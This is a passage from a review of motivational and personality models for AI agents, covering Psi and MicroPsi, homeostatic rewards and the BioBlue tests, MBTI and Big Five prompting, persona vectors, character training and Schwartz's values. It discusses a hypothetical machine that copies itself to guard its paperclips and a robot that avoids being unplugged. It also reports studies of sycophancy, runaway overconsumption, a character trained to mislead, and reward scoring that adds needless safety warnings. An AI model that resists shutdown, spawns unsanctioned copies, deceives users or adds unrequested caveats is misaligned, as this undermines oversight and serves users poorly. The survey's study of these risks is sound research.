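The agent then became bored, as Dörner described it. Meeting a need that has barely fallen adds little competence, so an agent with an efficient routine slowly loses competence and goes exploring to regain it. Exploring is useful if a pool dries up, because the agent may already have found another. It is also one of the few cases so far in which a design prepares an agent for situations nobody planned for, without a rule for each.

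Dörner and colleagues argue that people in a new environment go through phases similar to the agent's. To make the comparison easier, they gave the agent a face and a set of spoken remarks, such as a complaint that everything is too hard. They wrote the remarks themselves and linked each one to an internal state, and they insist that an agent that says it is helpless really is helpless. McDermott would probably have asked how the same state sounds without the remarks, for example in a log entry that reads "competence 0.1, no plan found".

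*Das Leben von Ψ* accepts that looking plausible is a weak test, although it reports that early versions of the agent failed it miserably. Adjusting the agent until it reproduces a particular person's behaviour would be a harder test, but the adjusting itself might produce the fit. The paper considers prediction the best test. Researchers would put people and agents in the same unfamiliar world and check whether both make the same mistakes and take equally long to learn which places are dangerous. The paper proposes this experiment but reports no results. *PSI* (2013), a later article by Dörner and Dominik Güss, claims only "some evidence for the validity of the theory". Even a close match with human players would not show that the needs were responsible, since any agent that learns by trial and error will be clumsy at first and efficient later. Adding a second agent with the same memory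 and planner but different needs would make the comparison more informative.

MicroPsi has been used for a wider range of tasks but has not been tested more rigorously. *Artwork creation by a cognitive architecture* (2016) mentions tests on some practical control applications and describes a digital painter based on MicroPsi. In another demonstration, Bach's team watched videos of actors and marked each event that would satisfy or frustrate a need, such as a success or a rejection. The software then displayed the actor's changing modulators in real time. The results looked plausible, but people had already done the hard part by deciding what each event meant to the actor. The team said a full psychological study was beyond the scope of the work.

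OpenPsi, a variant for the open-source AI project OpenCog, goes back to a 2011 doctoral thesis by Cai Zhenhua, who tried the model on simple virtual agents in a 3D world. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) calls this line of work "in some ways crude and oversimplified", but considers it an adequate account of how emotions connect with the rest of a mind. It adds that builders will only sometimes want to give a machine rough equivalents of human emotions. In the 2026 design for chat agents, OpenPsi adjusts the modulators according to how new, helpful, laborious or risky a situation is.

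### Where the list of needs comes from

The bodily needs follow from how the machine works, since a steam engine stops without water and a delivery robot stops without charge. The needs for certainty and competence also have a functional justification, because an agent that explores before it has to will cope better when its surroundings change. A researcher could test this by removing the need for certainty and counting how many agents die on unfamiliar islands. Psi's needs therefore have a better basis than Plutchik's eight emotions, which rest largely on judgements about words.

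The case is weaker for social needs. Dörner has one, affiliation. MicroPsi adds nurturing, legitimacy, status, justice and affection, and lists aesthetics among the cognitive needs. Nothing about a machine's construction requires a need for status. These additions come from observing people, as Maslow's list did, and psychologists disagree about them in the same way. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* notes that psychologists group human needs in several ways, and *The role of motivation in complex problem solving* treats Dörner's account as one of three rivals, alongside Maslow's and David McClelland's. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* replaces the list of needs when the agent only holds conversations. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a blog series that also bases motivation on drives, asks researchers to discover the full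 set of human drives, which it compares to an unfinished periodic table.

The need for competence looks harmless but can lead to destructive behavior. Dörner and colleagues point out that any effective action raises competence, even wrecking a telephone box. A robot that had failed at deliveries all morning could restore its competence by breaking a window. Its designer could count only approved achievements, but would then have to list them, and the need was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

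### Enough paperclips

Set-points have also attracted interest as a safety measure. A standard worry about advanced AI is that a machine told to make paperclips will never have a reason to stop. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* that living things don't pursue food or warmth this way. They keep many quantities within a healthy range (homeostasis), and too much is harmful as well as too little. He suggests rewarding a machine by

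reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)².

Suppose a machine is 6 units short of food and 2 short of water, with equal weights. One more unit of food reduces the penalty from 36 to 25, a gain of 11, while one more unit of water reduces it from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. The machine therefore works on the need furthest from its target, and once both are on target it has no reason to act. A machine with a target of 100 paperclips would stop at 100, because making ten more would raise its penalty by 100.

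MicroPsi's needs are bounded in a weaker sense. Their value can't rise above 1, so a surplus brings neither benefit nor penalty. Under Pihlakas's formula, the Sugarscape agent that hoarded energy would lose points for the excess.

Pihlakas expects a machine with bounded goals to rest when it has met them, and to be easier to interrupt than a maximiser. The island agent is a partial counterexample. Its needs all had set-points, but its competence kept falling, so it left a comfortable routine to look for adventure. A designer who wants a machine that rests could remove the need for competence, but would lose the exploration that prepared the agent for a dried-up pool. A need with a set-point can also be strong. A robot with an almost empty battery has a strong reason to avoid a technician who wants to take it off the charger.

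A reader of Pihlakas's essay raised a more serious objection, about a machine that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is too "lazy" to do much about it. The machine could still rent a server and start a copy of itself without the laziness. Since there is no limit to how sure the machine wants to be that it has the right number, the copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips, perhaps by building a fortress around it.

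Squaring makes this worse at first. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief will take all 100 paperclips, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100², or 100 points, the same as if ten were already missing. A wall that cut the chance to 0.01 per cent would reduce the expected penalty by 99 points. A better wall that cut it to 0.0001 per cent would reduce the penalty by only 0.99 more, so a machine with other things to do should soon stop improving the wall. It might continue if a copy could do the work while taking almost nothing away from its other tasks.

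Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but said that set-points are necessary for safety, not sufficient. He denied that making a copy has no downside for the original machine, since it is accountable for what the copy does, and said that a properly built copy would have many bounded goals of its own. He added that whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the machine doesn't need to guard them forever. The reply is reasonable for a machine that already has accountability among its goals, but the objection concerned a machine whose only goal is paperclips. Another reader thought the approach excellent for systems of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves, which seems fair.

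### Two targets at once

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turns these ideas into eight main test environments, small grid worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the agent loses points if it has eaten too little or too much. In another, it must balance food and drink, since a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Further versions add gold and silver, which the agent may collect without limit but with diminishing returns. Food grows back more slowly when little is left, so a greedy agent can wipe out its supply. In the environments with two agents, an agent earns points for letting the other reach the food.

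*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models a simpler version in text. At each step the model read the current levels and chose how much to consume. Random changes pushed the levels up or down, and the model could lower a level that was too high only by waiting. The researchers ran each test ten times for 100 steps with two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target, and they waited when they had to. They often did well for a while with two independent levels, each with a target of 100, but then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overconsume the second resource at step 42 and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it kept increasing its consumption, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 units above the target. The first level stayed close to its target in both runs.

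The models also struggled to balance two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns, so that dividing effort between them was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced, then put everything into the first goal and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A reminder in the instructions to balance the goals helped but didn't prevent such failures. In the test with food that grows back, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and often cycled through the same amounts to no purpose.

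Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this behaviour resembles that of a runaway optimiser and suggest several possible causes. Training may have taught the models that more is better, or led them to add up rewards in a way that favours extremes. The models may also have been copying their own recent actions, which they could see in the message history. This explanation fits the steady increases of five units at a time particularly well. It would also be easy to test by removing the history, which the task didn't require. If the models then behaved well with only the current levels and targets, the problem would be imitation rather than anything like a desire for more.

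It is hard to judge how common the failures are. *BioBlue* presents selected runs and no overall scores. Its abstract says the models "often" drift into runaway behaviour, but a follow-up, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says they "occasionally flip" into it. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

The results also don't count against Psi, because its targets are part of the code that selects each action, while the language models read theirs in the instructions and had to keep acting on them for 100 steps. A one-line program that consumed the shortfall in each resource, and nothing when there was none, would have passed the test with two levels. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes an intermediate approach that builds target ranges and diminishing returns into the rewards used to train a model. *BioBlue*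 could measure whether a model trained this way would still keep to its targets at step 100.

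## Personality types and traits in language models

*BioBlue* gave language models numerical targets in their instructions. Other developers specify a personality instead, usually one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types or a position on the Big Five traits. These two schemes describe how people differ, whereas Maslow's and Dörner's lists cover needs that everyone shares. A developer who asks for an "introverted" or "agreeable" assistant hopes the word will determine how the assistant acts.

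### Sixteen types and five traits

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in the 1940s from the ideas of the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung. Their questionnaire has four scales, with a letter for each end. Extraverts (E) draw energy from company and introverts (I) from solitude. Sensing types (S) attend to concrete facts, and intuitive types (N) to patterns and possibilities. Thinking types (T) decide by logic, and feeling types (F) by the effect on people. Judging types (J) like firm plans, while perceiving types (P) like to keep their options open. A person's four letters, such as INTJ, give one of 16 types.

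The Big Five personality traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). Psychologists derived them from data rather than from a theory. They collected adjectives that describe people, asked participants to rate themselves or their acquaintances, and repeatedly found five groups of adjectives using factor analysis. Each person gets a score on each trait instead of being assigned a type.

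If introverts and extraverts were two kinds of people, their scores should form two peaks with few people in between. MBTI scores mostly form a single hump, and Bess and Harvey found in 2002 that the two peaks in some earlier data were largely an artefact of the scoring method. The line between I and E therefore falls where people are most crowded, and a few different answers can change a letter. If the scores are normally distributed, the line is at the median, and two sittings of the test correlate at r, then

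chance of keeping a letter = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With a test-retest correlation of 0.85, which is good for a questionnaire, a person has an 82 per cent chance of keeping the same letter on one scale. If the scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 46 per cent. This is close to the result of a study in which about half the people retested after five weeks had changed at least one letter.

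The MBTI's record of prediction is also weak. In 1991 the US National Research Council found too little good research to justify using it in career counselling. McCrae and Costa showed in 1989 that each of its scales correlates with one of the Big Five traits, so the scales do measure something. But the MBTI has no counterpart to neuroticism, and it discards information by dividing each scale into two categories.

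Researchers have found much the same Big Five traits in dozens of countries, though not among the Tsimane, a people of Bolivian farmers and foragers. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which the traits predict mortality, divorce and success at work. These links are modest, and the traits predict particular actions even less well. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in people, or 4 per cent of the variance. The Big Five is still the better choice for describing people.

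### The fast couriers

A trait can describe a population accurately without being part of any mechanism. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a factor found by comparing people accounts for differences between them, but that separate evidence is needed to show it causes anything within one person. In 2004, Peter Molenaar argued on mathematical grounds that patterns across people are certain to match patterns within a person over time only if everyone follows the same dynamics and those dynamics never change. People rarely meet these conditions because they learn, age and fall ill.

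Suppose three couriers each work a slow day, an ordinary day and a fast day. The table gives their parcels per hour, followed by their errors per hundred parcels.

| Courier | Slow day | Ordinary day | Fast day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 parcels, 7 errors | 12 parcels, 8 errors | 14 parcels, 9 errors |
| Ben | 16 parcels, 4 errors | 18 parcels, 5 errors | 20 parcels, 6 errors |
| Cleo | 22 parcels, 1 error | 24 parcels, 2 errors | 26 parcels, 3 errors |

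Ben averages six more parcels an hour than Ana and makes three fewer errors, and Cleo leads Ben by the same amounts. Across couriers, each extra parcel an hour is therefore associated with 0.5 fewer errors, but within each courier it is associated with 0.5 more.

A psychologist who compared the couriers might find a factor called "competence" that goes with high speed and few errors. This factor would help an employer decide whom to hire. But a builder who treated it as a mechanism would make a robot that sped up whenever it made mistakes, which would cause more mistakes.

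Traits describe how people differ, so a list of them can leave out mechanisms that everyone shares, including those a builder needs most. If three couriers all stopped to drink at the same level of thirst, thirst would explain no differences between them and would not appear as a trait. But a robot courier with no equivalent of thirst would run out of charge.

### Traits as settings

Some psychologists have tried to explain the mechanism behind traits. Colin DeYoung's cybernetic theory, published in 2015, treats a person as a system that chooses goals, acts, compares the results with the goals and adjusts. Everyone uses this process, and traits are differences in its settings. Extraversion reflects how strongly a person responds to rewards, and neuroticism how strongly she responds to threats and uncertainty. Conscientiousness protects long-term goals from distraction, agreeableness helps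 a person adapt her goals to other people's, and openness drives her to explore ideas and information.

The delivery robot's penalty for damage, W, is already a setting of this kind. A robot with a high W turns back when it sees the dog, and someone comparing several robots might call it neurotic. But W has no effect unless the robot also has sensors, a planner and a way to weigh damage against late parcels.

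William Fleeson studied how behavior varies within a person by asking people to report several times a day how they had just been behaving. Most acted like introverts at some times and like extraverts at others, but each person's average hardly changed from week to week. His whole trait theory defines a trait as this distribution of momentary states and explains it by the person's goals and how they interpret each situation. An extravert is talkative more often than other people but still keeps quiet in a library, whereas a robot built to copy only her average talkativeness would talk there.

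Stephen Read and his colleagues built neural networks in which situations activate motives, and the motives compete to control behaviour. Some motives are to gain rewards, such as friendship, and others are to avoid harms, such as rejection. In a much simpler example, a party offers company worth 0.6 but carries a risk of embarrassment of 0.4. Mara counts both at face value, so she goes. Joe counts the risk double, as 0.8, so he stays at home. If a friend offers to come with him and this halves the risk to 0.2, Joe counts it as 0.4 and goes. His sensitivity to embarrassment is the same both times, so one mechanism produces both his stable trait and his changing behaviour.

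A network model of motives comes much closer to a motivational specification than the word "introvert" does, because it can be run as a program. But its builders had to choose the motives and the strength of the connections, and they could not have derived those choices from the Big Five, because many different mechanisms could produce the same five factors across a population.

### Agents with Myers-Briggs types

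A prompt that asks a language model to act like an INTJ relies on whatever the model has learned about INTJs, or about people who fit the description. Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, using a system called MBTI-in-Thoughts. They wrote three kinds of prompt for the 16 types. One was a short tag such as "Respond from an ISFP perspective", another drew on a summary of MBTI theory, and the third described the character at length without naming the type.

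The agents took the 60-question test on the 16Personalities website as a check that the prompts had worked. GPT-4o mini answered in character, and the types separated clearly on every scale except sensing and intuition. This is a lenient test because the prompt also included four worked examples that matched the intended type, so a model could do well just by imitating them. In one example, an introvert disagreed with a statement about enjoying impromptu get-togethers.

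Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote stories for 100 prompts from an online forum, and a language model scored them. When given a feeling type, Qwen3-235B wrote more emotional and personal stories with happier endings than it did when given a thinking type or in either of two controls, one with no added personality and one told to write as an expert. The controls did about as well on cohesion and repetition.

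The largest differences appeared in games between two GPT-4o agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Thinking types defected in about 90 per cent of rounds and feeling types in about 50 per cent. Feeling types changed strategy about twice as often. Across several games, introverts did what they had announced 54 per cent of the time, and extraverts did so 33 per cent of the time.

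Besta and colleagues suggest using thinking types where an agent has to maximise its own payoff. Whether that works depends on the opponent. If players choose independently at these rates, a thinking type earns about 2.85 points a round against a feeling type, which earns 0.85. But two thinking types earn only 1.29 each, while two feeling types earn 2.25. A company that used agents on both sides of a negotiation would therefore probably do worse with thinking types than with feeling types.

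It is doubtful that the types add anything to plain instructions. Before writing stories, the agents had to explain how the task related to their personality, and the prompt made it "absolutely necessary" to mention their traits in the reasoning. In the games, they had to consider their personality when choosing both a message and an action. The story controls show that the personality prompts had an effect, but Besta and colleagues didn't compare an INFP with an agent asked only to write warmly. For the games, they don't report how often agents defected without an assigned personality. Their long personality descriptions are mostly plain instructions, such as to be logical or compassionate, and on the questionnaire these descriptions separated the types nearly as well as prompts that named the types.

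More elaborate characters don't necessarily differ more. In *Humanoid Artificial Consciousness Designed with Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) created 16 characters, one for each personality type, and gave each one memories, moods and its own ranking of Maslow's five needs. The characters then reacted to ten situations, including a relative locking their keys in the car as an April Fools' prank. Kim and colleagues report that the differences between characters were "not very significant". This suggests that the situation determined most of what the characters did, which may be realistic, since most people would be annoyed about the keys whatever their type.

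### Questionnaires and conduct

An agent that answers a questionnaire like an agreeable person may not behave like one. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 language models that had been trained to follow instructions, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, meaning self-control in pursuit of goals. They also performed tasks that gave five measures of behaviour:

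- **Risk-taking:** the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards won points and bad ones lost them.
- **Stereotyping:** it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names associated with different social groups.
- **Calibration:** it answered factual questions and stated its confidence, which the researchers compared with its accuracy.
- **Consistency:** it reviewed those answers and stated its confidence again.
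- **Sycophancy:** it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had disagreed.

Predictions for most pairs of trait and task came from research on people, which has found, for example, that extraverts take more risks. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen3-235B, at 82 per cent, was the only individual model clearly above chance.

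Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable and tested whether they could detect the instruction from the models' questionnaire answers and behavior. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's agreeableness score multiplied the odds that it had received the instruction by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Other wordings of the instruction had slightly larger but inconsistent effects on sycophancy. Telling models to be self-controlled likewise changed their questionnaire answers but not how many cards they turned over.

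These results don't contradict those from MBTI-in-Thoughts. Its game prompts included a reminder of the agent's personality at the moment of choice, and most people could guess how a cold logician would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. How many cards a self-controlled person would turn over is less obvious, since that depends on the odds. A trait word may change a model's behavior mainly where a stereotype already links the trait to that behavior.

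The near-chance agreement is hard to interpret because the human predictions come from comparing people with one another, while Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing its runs under different prompts and degrees of randomness. A pattern found across people may not hold within one person or one model. Even a model with real and stable traits could therefore fail this test, just as Ana would if someone expected her to make fewer errors on her fast days because faster couriers make fewer errors.

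Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by comparing models with one another. Instead of the Big Five, he used 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and each model answered all of them 30 times. A factor analysis produced five dimensions that don't correspond to the Big Five. He named them responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

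The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings that 151 people gave to samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, although raters agreed more about that dimension than about any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the models' scores on it barely predicted how many words they wrote.

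The questionnaire lacked construct validity, since a score for guardedness didn't measure how guarded a model was. It was still excellent by the usual internal standards, with consistent answers and factors that reappeared when Contreras split the data. The answers also depended on the format. When he asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from the questionnaire. *FATE-5* (2026), which aims to control the Big Five on a continuous scale, also cites evidence that question format can substantially change a model's apparent personality.

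More specific questions predict conduct better, at least briefly. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about the Big Five and about a particular action, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". The table shows how well the answers about the action predicted conduct when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
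|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Even within the same conversation, no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 on these tasks. The researchers again compared runs of the same model, but the specific questions worked under those conditions, so the method can't fully explain why the Big Five didn't.

The sycophancy result suggests that answering the questionnaire influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict. A model that has just written that it will stand its ground can still see that statement when the user disagrees, unless the disagreement comes in a new conversation. On stereotyping, however, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Developers who train models on a list of values must account for a similar gap between the values a model professes and how it acts.

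### Persona vectors

If questionnaires are unreliable, a developer can look for a trait in the model's internal activity. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user and to be candid. They then subtracted one average pattern of activity from the other:

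v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers, which average (3, 1) in flattering replies and (1, 2) in candid ones. The vector v is then the difference, (2, −1). Adding half of v to a neutral reply's activity of (2, 1.5) gives (3, 1), the average for flattery. Researchers call this addition steering. A real model has thousands of such numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers find emotion vectors in much the same way.

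Chen and colleagues concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). Steering along a trait's vector made the model show that trait, and training that moved the model's activity in that direction made the trait more common. They could also add the vector during training, so that the training data pushed the model less in that direction, and remove it afterwards. Like Panksepp's brain stimulation, these interventions provide causal evidence. But the three traits reflect developers' worries and don't come from any psychological taxonomy.

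Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a much longer list, also made for the purpose. With Claude's help, they drew up 275 roles, including a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, and recorded the activity of three open models playing each one. In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension that ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling an AI assistant. When they repeated the exercise with 240 trait words, "conscientious" and "calm" both fell at the assistant end, although psychologists assign them to different Big Five traits.

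This method resembles the one behind the Big Five, with roles in place of people, so it could have the same weakness. Unlike Big Five researchers, though, Lu and colleagues could test the dimension by moving models along it. Steering a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Ordinary conversation could also move a model in that direction, as when Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a simulated exchange with a distressed user and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. Limiting how far the models' activity could move along this dimension reduced such responses without making the models less capable. The dimension may also exist before assistant training, since *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that steering has related effects in models that haven't had that training.

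Other researchers do steer models with psychologists' traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a vector for each of the Big Five and uses them to measure a model's personality without relying on a questionnaire. Changing the traits seems harder. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), which uses the ideas behind the MBTI, cites one finding that Big Five vectors detect traits well but are weaker at steering, and another that they aren't independent. If the vectors for extraversion and agreeableness have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving a model two units towards extraversion also moves it one unit towards agreeableness. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduces this interference by deriving each vector after applying the earlier ones.

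Traits narrower than openness or extraversion may be more useful to builders. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) derives a vector for altruism in a small Qwen model and studies its effect on strategic games. It is clear what an altruistic player should do with a shared pot of money, but hard to predict what an open or extraverted one would do.

### Training a character

Companies also train character into a model's weights. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic aims for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, while OpenAI trains its models to follow a published behavior specification. Neither is a psychologist's taxonomy. Since the companies don't disclose their full methods, Maiya and colleagues developed an open version and used it to give three small models 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

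Training for each character began with about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions while following these statements, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, which became further training data.

Maiya and colleagues tested the result by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. On average, the trained models kept their characters better than models given characters by prompts or steering. A language model also judged the trained models' replies more coherent than steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model tested. This judge had also written the example answers, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

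Much of the change was in manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of one model all declined, each in its own style. But the malicious character's statements included one about giving plausible advice that misleads people. After the Llama model was trained on these statements, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67 to 54 per cent, probably because it had learned to give wrong answers. A statement about how to answer questions had changed the model's behaviour, which the word "disagreeable" might not have done.

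Statements like these are closer to a motivational specification than a trait score is, because they connect a situation with a way of acting. But they don't resolve trade-offs. The humorous character's statements call for levity even on serious topics and for teasing that remains respectful. If a user writes that her father died this morning, the model has to decide whether any joke would be respectful, and the statements don't specify whether her grief takes priority over levity.

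## Schwartz's basic values as a target for training language models

A list of character traits leaves open which aim takes priority when two conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his theory of basic values around such priorities. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have adopted his ten values as a target for language models.

### Ten goals in a circle

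Schwartz defined values as broad goals that guide a person's choices across many situations and that each person ranks by importance. A value differs from a trait, since a timid person may still consider adventure important. The table paraphrases the definitions in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It follows the order of Schwartz's circle, so the values in the first and last rows are adjacent on the circle.

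| Value | Goal | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and exploring independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
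| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict because pursuing one tends to obstruct the other. A woman who leaves a steady job to sail round the world gives up security for stimulation, and a manager who takes credit for a friend's work sacrifices benevolence for power.

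In 1992 Schwartz published a test of the theory in 20 countries. People rated how important several dozen specific values were as guiding principles in their lives. An algorithm then placed two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The predicted circle appeared in most samples, and the data eventually covered 82 countries. This is better evidence about motivation than Plutchik's, because people rated what mattered to them rather than how similar two words were.

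The evidence has several weak points. Many of the early samples consisted of teachers and students. The original survey didn't work well in about 5 per cent of samples, mostly from poorer or rural places, so Schwartz and his colleagues wrote a simpler questionnaire in which people compare themselves with short portraits. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) cites a test of a later version in 49 cultural groups. The boundaries between values are also less certain than their order around the circle. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz could separate only seven values in a short questionnaire used across Europe, and Schwartz later divided the same circle into 19 values.

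Part of the opposition between values comes from the scoring. Some people rate every value as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings. The person's scores then add up to about zero, so a high score on one value lowers the others. If ten ratings were independent and varied equally, this subtraction alone would make every pair correlate at −1/9, or −0.11. It makes opposite values look slightly more opposed, but it can't produce the circular arrangement of values, because it affects every pair alike.

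Schwartz's circle of values describes differences between people, so it may not hold within a single agent that has to choose between security and stimulation.

### Scoring a reply on ten values

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the ten values as the axes of a space in which developers could both measure and train a model. Yao and colleagues argued that "helpful, honest and harmless", which developers often use as a goal, is vague, that lists of harms such as insults and breaches of privacy only cover harms somebody has thought of, and that a verdict of "unsafe" doesn't explain what was wrong. One of their examples is manipulation at work, which existing lists left out but the ten values can describe.

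GPT-4 labelled replies to 2,500 questions written to provoke harmful answers, with two replies to each question from open models. For each of 58 specific values, which belong to Schwartz's ten basic values, it marked whether a reply supported the value (1), opposed it (−1) or had no connection with it (0). GPT-4 labelled each reply with five different prompts, and the majority answer counted. Where the five answers disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology decided.

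One question was how much hitmen cost. The first reply warned that hiring one is illegal and offered help, while the second gave a range of prices.

| Reply | Achievement | Conformity | Security | Benevolence | Other six values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Price list | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer would then choose a target vector and reward replies for being close to it, for example by minimising

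distance = Σ (target − reply)².

Suppose the target is 1 for conformity, security, benevolence and universalism, and 0 for the rest. The warning differs from the target only on universalism, so its distance is 1. The price list's distance is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11. Yao and colleagues suggest using a distance like this in reinforcement learning, or collecting example replies that match the target. Their 2023 paper doesn't report a training run.

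The arithmetic gives the right answer here, but it has odd effects elsewhere. The price list scores 0 on benevolence, which treats helping to arrange a murder as unrelated to anyone's welfare. A fixed target also ignores the situation. If a plain pasta recipe scores 1 for achievement and 0 for everything else, its distance from the target is 5. Adding a warning about sharp knives would add a point for security and lower the distance to 4, so the model would learn to put unnecessary safety warnings in recipes.

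Training also needs an automatic evaluator, since nobody can label every reply by hand. The best one in *Value FULCRA* was right 83 per cent of the time overall, but only 63 per cent for benevolence. All five evaluators reached at least 93 per cent for hedonism and stimulation, probably because few replies involved those values, so "no connection" was usually correct. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) used a different detector, with an F1 score of only 0.66. A model trained against detectors like these could learn to exploit their mistakes.

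### Turning values up and down

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, wanted to control how strongly a model expresses a value as well as whether it does. Direct ratings of strength turned out to be unreliable. When several language models rated the same texts, they disagreed in 48 per cent of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Asking the models to rank texts instead reduced this to 29 per cent. For two texts with strengths a and b,

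P(first ranks above second) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so a text that is one unit stronger should win 73 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues fitted strengths to thousands of such comparisons and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10.

They then told ten models to act like a person who valued or rejected something, either slightly or strongly. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a long way in both directions, even away from benevolence. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted much less, especially when told to reject a value. Among the values, conformity hardly moved, hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, and security mostly went down because it was already high.

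When Kim and colleagues gave a model five targets at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. A model given a strong positive target for universalism and a strong negative one for benevolence ended up close to neutral on benevolence. Conformity could fall even when its target was slightly positive. Setting a target for each of Schwartz's ten values therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will meet all of them.

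In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) studied the side effects of changing one of a model's values. They wrote 29,568 test items in which someone in an everyday scene acts for or against a value. Four models judged these actions before and after an intervention meant to raise security or to lower power, stimulation or hedonism.

Their measure depends on whether values shift in the same scenes. Suppose security rises by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in four scenes. If conformity rises by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two have a rank correlation of 1. If tradition rises by 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, its average rise is the same as conformity's, but its correlation with security is 0. The overall "tax" combines the correlations R between all pairs:

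tax = √(ΣR²) / √10.

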